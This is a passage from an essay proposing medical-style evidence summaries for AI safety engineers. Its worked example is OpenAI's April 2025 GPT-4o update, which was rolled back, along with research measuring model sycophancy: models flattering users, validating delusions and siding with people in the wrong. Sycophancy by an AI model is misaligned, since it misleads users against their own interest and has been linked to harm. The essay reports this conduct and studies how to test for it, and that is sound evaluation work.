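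Editors could lower certainty by one level if the results come from an earlier generation of the model, and by another if they come from a different kind of product. A well-run experiment on an older model in a similar product would rate as moderate, and the page would read "probably reduces successful attacks". If the developer had also evaluated its own safeguard, the rating would fall to low and the wording would change to "may reduce". These steps are arbitrary, so editors would need to compare their ratings on the same studies before anyone relied on them. A new test on the current model could restore the level lost for indirectness.

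### What medicine has that AI safety lacks

AI safety has no established equivalent of a randomised trial that follows people in ordinary life and records what happens to them. Most experiments count successful attacks or harmful answers in a test, which is closer to measuring cholesterol than counting heart attacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release don't reliably predict risk or usefulness afterwards.

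Companies could run some of these trials, since they already assign users at random to different versions of a product. But serious failures are rare, so the trials would have to be large. If attackers hijack one session in 10,000 and a safeguard halves that, a trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large company could collect that many in days, but a small one never could. The company would also have to notice each hijacking, and attackers who found the unprotected sessions might concentrate on them, which would make the safeguard look better than it is.

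Antibiotic resistance is medicine's closest parallel to an attacker who adapts, but attackers adapt much faster than bacteria, and on purpose. AI safety also lacks a large stock of systematic reviews, so whoever writes a summary would have to appraise many of the studies herself.

### When should the page tell the engineer what to do?

A strong recommendation suits a decision that nearly every informed team would make the same way. How to handle the certificate error is one such decision. No sensible team would release an app that accepts any certificate, so a balanced list of pros and cons would waste the engineer's time. Requiring a person's approval before an assistant makes a large payment probably deserves a strong recommendation too, even though the direct evidence is thin, because approval takes little effort and a mistake could lose a lot of money.

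Other decisions depend on how much weight people give to different harms. A strict filter on a health chatbot stops more dangerous answers but also refuses more frightened people with reasonable questions. A decision aid could show how often to expect each outcome in 1,000 conversations at three filter settings. The team would then have to choose openly instead of accepting the software's default.

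The comparison with patients is imperfect, though, because a patient who refuses a statin takes the risk herself, whereas a product team gets the benefit of an early release while its users bear much of the risk. The team's preference for speed therefore deserves less respect than a patient's dislike of tablets. An aid for engineers should state who would be harmed under each option, and someone who can speak for those people should take part in the decision. Otherwise, the team could use the aid to make a choice it had already made look respectable.

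It also matters whether the team can reverse its decision. The team can restore an old filter setting the next day, so a one-page aid in the release meeting is enough. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download them and the company can't recall them. Like a decision about surgery, that decision deserves a longer document and time to read it before the meeting.

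### A page, an answer or an automatic check?

There are three plausible ways to get the evidence to an engineer. An edited page is the easiest to defend. Everyone sees the same text, an auditor can check it, and an engineer can show it to a product manager who is pressing to ship. The Mayo Clinic trial also gives some reason to think that a concise reference helps people find the right answer, though a page can only help engineers who open it.

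An AI system could answer her questions from an edited collection, inside the tool she already uses. She could describe the refund limit, the model and the other safeguards, and get an answer about that combination. The same collection could also serve coding agents, which follow specific instructions well. UpToDate's Expert AI works this way, but it scored low in the NYU comparison, so good source material doesn't guarantee good answers. The engineer would also still have to think to ask.

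The third possibility is a safe default or an automatic check, which needs no reading. The software could refuse to connect to a server with the wrong certificate, or test the assistant against a set of hidden instructions before each release. Of the three, only this one helps somebody who, like most of the Android developers, isn't thinking about security.

Companies are already building checks of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools that NVIDIA launched in December. It combines shared risk definitions, tests, and further training to correct weaknesses. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses the same definitions in an index that tests both harmful and legitimate requests, so a team can check whether a stronger safeguard makes a model less useful. The index therefore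 covers part of the cost field as well as the effect.

Engineers would probably learn to dismiss a check that failed every week for no good reason, as doctors dismiss most hospital alerts. A check also covers only what its designers thought of, and a team that passes may assume it has nothing else to worry about.

Automatic checks look best for small, recurring problems with a clear right answer, and edited pages for choices that somebody has to make and explain. AI answers would be a good way to find the right page, provided each answer links to the page it came from. All three require somebody to read the studies first and decide what counts as safe. If money were short, the work could start with a page and a check for each of the ten most common problems.

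### Thin evidence, short lives and no money

An AI safety summary is useful even when it says only that nobody knows the answer, because the engineer can skip the search and rely on her own test. The most serious objection to such summaries is that the field doesn't yet have enough evidence to summarise, but medicine often lacks evidence too, as Pettersen's count of Cochrane Clinical Answers showed.

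A neat page may make a guess look like a finding. Engineers may follow weak recommendations almost as readily as strong ones, as the doctors in Buenos Aires did. An editor with no useful evidence and no strong reason for caution should therefore publish "nobody knows" and a test instead of a recommendation. If most pages ended up this way, the objectors would be right, and the money would be better spent on experiments.

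The second objection is that the pages would be out of date within months. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared only two months after Opus 4.5, as thezvi notes, and few editors could rewrite everything at that pace. But some advice, such as "Don't let the assistant make large payments without approval", holds whichever model the shop uses, even when a figure behind it, such as "attacks succeed 2 times in 100", changes with the model. The page should separate the advice from the numbers and let the numbers expire first, either on a set date or when the developer releases a new version.

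AI safety also has an advantage here, because a computer can run the same thousand attacks against a new model in a few hours, whereas the sore throat trials can't be repeated overnight. The result would go straight into the effect field, much as MAGICapp's decision aids change when a panel updates its table. Editors would still have to add new attacks, or the numbers would improve simply because developers had trained their models on the old ones.

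Someone would also have to pay for the upkeep. If each review took two days, which is a guess, reviewing fifty pages four times a year would take 400 working days, or roughly two full-time editors. A large AI company could easily afford that, but volunteers would struggle to sustain it. Companies may hope that a competitor will pay, since everybody could read the result. But companies whose teams write their own internal guidance, as many in Yildirim's study did, are already paying for similar work.

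Governments are the most natural funders. The UK's AI Security Institute helped provide the secretariat for Bengio and colleagues, and a public body produced the Australian sore throat aid. Industry money would probably arrive sooner, as it did for Model Risk Bench, but NVIDIA, which funded it, also promotes its own AI models and so has an interest in the test results. Any company that funds the pages should have no say in the ratings, and the editors should publish who pays them.

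The last objection is that a short page encourages box-ticking, and Madaio's participants were right to worry about this. Some teams will just open the page and click "done" if a manager requires it before release, but without that requirement, many teams under pressure will skip it.

Requiring a result instead of a ticked box can make this a little harder. A team would record how many hidden instructions it tried, how many succeeded and which version of the model it used, and someone outside the team could repeat a few of the attempts. A dishonest team could still choose easy attacks. But most teams are probably short of time rather than dishonest, and for them running the supplied test might take little longer than justifying skipping it.

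## What would such a summary say about one real release decision?

The summary would advise the team to test the new model for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users against the facts or their own interest), and to hold the release if the new model is clearly more sycophantic than the current one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, without testing specifically for sycophancy, and withdrew the update within days. Researchers have since published enough on sycophancy to fill most of a summary, but very little on how often it causes serious harm.

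### Four days in April

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller and slightly different explanation.

OpenAI trains the model partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

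Before release, the model generally did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. In an A/B test, where a small number of users get the new model, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release process didn't include a test for it. Managers released the model because they gave the good test results more weight than a few people's impressions.

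The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time.

OpenAI then promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The accounts don't include a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version, so outsiders can't tell how much worse it was.

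### Why good ratings don't settle it

Suppose an engineer's team has tuned a chatbot partly on user ratings. It ships in a week, and the A/B test has gone well. She wants to know how to check for sycophancy and whether to delay the release.

She can't find this out from the A/B test. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a more flattering model could easily improve all three. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The 2025 preprint of the same title reports a difference in rated quality of about 9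 per cent.

It is less clear that training on ratings makes models sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human choices between answers. In one set, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. In another, there was almost no gap. Much of the preference was also for answers that agreed with users who were right.

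Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models had mostly become sycophantic by the end of an earlier stage, when they learned from example answers. One of them, OLMo 3, also went from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent on agreement with users' opinions after a later stage of training.

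Neither study reproduced OpenAI's change, which added a new signal to a finished product, so they don't refute the company's explanation. They do suggest that the engineer should test the final model after every substantial change, not only after those involving user ratings.

### Choosing a test

Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways, all of them incomplete. SycEval, ELEPHANT and a set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues are established tests, and Yang's team used all three. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asks people to rate conversations, and its developers tested it with 877 participants.

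| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Correct answers the model abandons when the user objects | Personal advice |
| Perez's opinion questions | Agreement with the user's stated views | Open-ended replies, since there are only two options |
| ELEPHANT | Replies that validate the user, soften criticism, accept the user's account or absolve both sides of one quarrel | Long conversations, and whether the support was appropriate |
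| SycoDrift | Agreement with claims that call for correction | Real users, since the 3,298 messages are synthetic |
| Social Sycophancy Scale | How sycophantic people find a conversation | Whether the model's advice was right |

The choice of test can reverse the result. Klem and Peters (2026) note in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. For a general chatbot, ELEPHANT seems the better starting point because it covers personal advice, which was OpenAI's main worry after the rollback. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The readers can be mistaken, but the team only needs to know whether the new model sides with the wrong person more often than the old one does.

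The engineer should also vary the wording. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) kept the situation the same and changed how the user described it. Models often became more sycophantic when the user asked for validation or added emotional pressure, and an average score can hide this effect.

She should also run the test in the app itself, with memory switched on. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, 14 models agreed inappropriately in an average of 7 more cases per 100. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase was about half as large or less.

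### How current models score

Klem and Peters compared four models in their public apps and through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses, giving each the same ELEPHANT prompts. The table shows the share of results that counted as sycophantic, with all four kinds of sycophancy combined.

| Model | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
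| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

A team that tested only through the API would have underestimated what app users get from three of these models and overestimated it for DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek result is mainly because its model absolved both sides of the same quarrel in 82.3 per cent of cases through the API, compared with 43.0 per cent in the app.

ChatGPT has the highest sycophancy score in the app, which suggests OpenAI may not have kept its 2025 promises. But these prompts are deliberately difficult, and ELEPHANT counts gently worded criticism as sycophancy. The results for overt praise are better. In an earlier study that Klem and Peters describe, GPT-5 scored less than half as high as GPT-4o on this measure in long conversations, both in ChatGPT and through the API.

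On SycoDrift, the 14 models' rates without a profile ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, and some Claude models were close to zero. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the app was higher, at 63.8 per cent, but the two tests count different things. The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic has already released Claude Sonnet 5.

### What sycophancy does to people

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by half a point. The effects were larger in the two experiments where people only imagined the conflict. A warmer or colder tone made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. A team therefore can't expect to solve the problem by adjusting the tone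 or adding a label.

These are intentions measured straight after one exchange. The blog post *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that, on a more concrete but exploratory measure from the same research, the share of people who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 per cent.

Evidence on longer use is only beginning to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title states its main finding, randomised 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks.

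The worst outcomes are documented only in case reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185, about half of them second-hand. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 59 cases and challenged them in three. Nobody knows how many conversations these cases came from, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

Even the main figure for how often models flatter users is easy to misread. Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". They appear to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 88 per cent on general advice questions, where the human rate was 39 per cent. A relative increase of 49 per cent would put them at 58 per cent. Lee reports that the highest-scoring model reached 94 per cent, 55 points above the human rate, which fits only the percentage-point reading.

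### Fixes and their side effects

*SWAY* (2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic, the quickest fix, left sycophancy largely unchanged and made some models worse. In *Beacon* (2025), instructions aimed at each model's most common error lowered most models' accuracy at choosing between two answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell from 88.0 to 78.67 per cent, and most of its errors were still the kind the instruction was supposed to prevent.

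Other results are more encouraging. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested four methods on three models, and the best one reduced sycophancy by 16 to 34 percentage points. Picking the best method after seeing the results probably exaggerates the benefit. Developers can also retrain the model. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on examples that separated the facts from the user's opinion lowered sycophancy on new questions, but retraining would be hard to do in a week.

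A fix for sycophancy can also make a model worse at changing its mind when it should, as the title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) indicates. The test therefore has to include users who are right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would pass.

### The summary

Here is the page the engineer would open, with all ten fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
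| Question | We tuned our chatbot partly on user ratings, and it ships in a week. How do we check for sycophancy, and should we delay? |
| Action | Run the test below in the app, with memory on (strong). Hold the release if the new model fails (conditional). A good A/B result is not a pass. |
| Exceptions | For companion or mental-health products, test long conversations too. For coding tools, test whether the model abandons correct answers. |
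| Effect | Eleven models sided with users in 510 of 1,000 quarrels where readers had blamed the user. A user profile may add 70 wrongly agreeable answers per 1,000. How much harm testing prevents is not known. |
| Certainty | Users probably prefer sycophantic answers (moderate). These answers probably make people less willing to apologise (moderate). API tests may understate sycophancy in the app (low). We do not know if telling the model to stop helps (very low). |
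| Cost | Perhaps three days' work for two people. Some fixes make answers worse. |
| Test | Send both models 1,000 posts whose writers readers blamed and 1,000 whose writers they didn't. Hold if the new model sides with 50 more of the first group or 50 fewer of the second. |
| Sources | Cheng and colleagues; Klem and Peters; Bhattacharjee and colleagues; *SWAY*; *Beacon* |
| Editor | None yet. Check the sources before relying on this page. |
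| Dates | Evidence to November 2026. Latest app tests: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Numbers expire in February 2027. |

The ratings follow the method that the previous section proposed for AI evidence, and a second editor might well disagree with some of them. An engineer who wanted the reasons would find them further down the page.

| Claim | Certainty | Reason |
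|---|---|---|
| Users prefer sycophantic answers | Moderate | Randomised experiments agree, but people judged one reply or one chat, not a product they had used for months |
| Sycophantic answers make people less willing to apologise | Moderate | The same experiments agree, but they measured intentions |
| A user profile increases wrongful agreement | Low | All 14 models moved the same way, but the profiles were synthetic and many of the models are old |
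| API tests understate sycophancy in the app | Low | One model in four went the other way, and newer versions may differ |
| Telling the model to stop reduces sycophancy | Very low | Results conflict between models, the models are old, and the test questions differ from real advice |

The limit of 50 comes from statistics, and no study shows how many extra sycophantic answers are too many. If a model sides with about half of the blamed writers, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 44 in 1,000 between two equally sycophantic models (the 95% margin, treating the two sets of answers as separate samples). A new model truly worse by 100 would almost always fail the test, but one worse by 50 would pass about half the time.

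A language model can grade the answers, as in most of these studies, but people should read a sample of at least 100 pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer. Expert testers can also use this blind reading to turn an impression into a count. The team should also repeat some prompts. When Klem and Peters sent the same prompt to an app three times, the three replies got the same score in only 76 per cent of cases.

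### Ship, change or hold?

Suppose the current model sides with 510 of the 1,000 blamed writers and the new one with 610. Both results are invented, though 510 matches the average that Cheng and colleagues found. The new model has failed, but the recommendation to hold is conditional, so the team still has a choice. The decision aid below is for the release meeting, which should include somebody who can speak for users.

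The team can ship the new model as it is, or ship it with changes, such as keeping user profiles out of conversations about personal advice and adding a corrective instruction. It can also hold the release for a week, which leaves users on the current model. The first three rows cover 1,000 conversations about a quarrel in which outsiders would blame the user.

| What happens | Ship | Ship with changes | Hold |
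|---|---|---|---|
| Replies side with the user | 610 | Not known until the team repeats the test | 510 |
| Users apologise or admit fault | About 600 | Not known | About 625 |
| Users come to serious harm, such as delusions | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Good answers lost because of the fix, per 1,000 | None | 93 in one small model; not known for this one | None |
| Users who miss a better answer because of the delay | None | None, unless the changes take longer than a week | Not known |
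| Can the team undo it? | It can restore the old model in about a day, but not what users did on its advice | The same | Yes, it can ship next week |

Before deciding, the team should answer two questions:

- What would users lose by waiting a week, and how do we know?
- If this model's advice damaged a friendship or a marriage, would we be content to explain why we didn't wait?

The second row is a rough calculation. It assumes, from Lee's figures, that 500 in 1,000 people apologise after a sycophantic reply and 750 in 1,000 after any other. With 100 more sycophantic replies per 1,000, about 25 fewer people apologise. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in 1,000 of them had asked about such a quarrel while the update was live, about 12,500 fewer people would have apologised.

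Holding the release looks right on these numbers unless the new model fixes something serious. Shipping with changes is reasonable only if the team makes them early enough to repeat the test, which it should be able to do within the week. If the new model had scored 520 instead of 610, the team could have shipped on time.

### Would it have changed the decision?

The question, sources and dates were easy to fill in. The exceptions and the cost are judgements. The effect field is half complete, because it should compare releases with and without the test, and nobody has made that comparison. The editor's field stays empty until somebody pays for an editor. In the decision aid, the most serious outcome is "not known" in every column. With so many users, even a very rare harm would affect people, but a team could take "not known" as permission to ignore the outcome.

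The numbers would stay valid for about three months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, about one every ten weeks, and an update can change the scores without changing the model's name. The advice not to rely on A/B tests should last much longer, because it depends on what people like to hear.

A summary written in April 2025 would have contained much less, because ELEPHANT appeared the following month and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues came later that year. But an editor could already have cited a 2024 paper by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. The editor could also have warned against trusting the A/B test and suggested a simple comparison of the two models.

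OpenAI's staff already knew about the risk, and the company's published principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, so they probably didn't need the warning. They lacked a test result and a rule that a bad result would stop the release. A summary could have helped with the test. The testers who felt something was off could have spent a day counting how often each model sided with people in the wrong. Since the change was obvious within two days of release, they would probably have found it.

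It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would then have waited. A failed test would have been more difficult to dismiss than the few people's impressions that OpenAI overruled. But OpenAI's process at the time didn't require anyone to run such a test or act on the result, and a page of advice couldn't have changed that.
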